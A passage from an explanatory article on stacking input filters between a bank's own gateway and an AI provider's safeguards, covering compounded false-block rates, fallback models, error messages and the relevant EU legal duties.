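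An average of 1% also doesn't show who gets blocked. If each gate wrongly stops 30% of security engineers' requests, two independent gates stop 51% of them. Verified access helps only with the provider's gate. The bank has to adjust its own gateway for the same people, or an engineer who passes the provider's identity check can still be blocked by the bank's filter.

A second gate is easier to justify when it checks for different things from the first. If the bank's gateway checks for account numbers and the provider's gate checks for exploits, each stops things the other would miss. The bank should therefore avoid buying a general-purpose filter that duplicates the provider's.

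A fallback model reverses these effects, because the second gate examines only requests the first has blocked. If each gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and they err independently, only 0.01% of them get no answer. But a harmful request needs to get past only one gate. If each gate misses 10% of harmful requests, 19% of them get an answer, 10% from the stronger model and 9% from the weaker one.

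Putting the bank's gateway first also means that the prompts it blocks never count towards a suspension of the bank's account. But if the gateway uses a hosted model as its classifier, that model may have its own gate and may refuse to examine the suspicious text. The bank's proxy should treat such a refusal as a missing verdict.

The engineer also needs to know which gate blocked her request. If it was the bank's gateway, her own colleagues can correct a mistaken block within minutes, and an appeal to Anthropic would waste time. The error message should therefore include the name of the gate and a contact.

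### What the law requires

European law gives duties to providers and companies but mostly lets them choose the method. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, must assess and reduce that risk. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its examples of safety measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. A provider that signs the code must keep the risk acceptable, but it can use measures other than a gate.

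The bank's duties come from other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that decides how to use personal data to take suitable measures to secure it, and a software company that handles the data for the bank has security duties too. Under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, a bank remains fully responsible for its own obligations when it buys technology from someone else. Neither law requires a prompt filter. But if an employee pastes customers' account numbers into a chatbot, the bank can't excuse itself by saying the provider's gate let the prompt through, because the provider built that gate to stop exploits and weapons.
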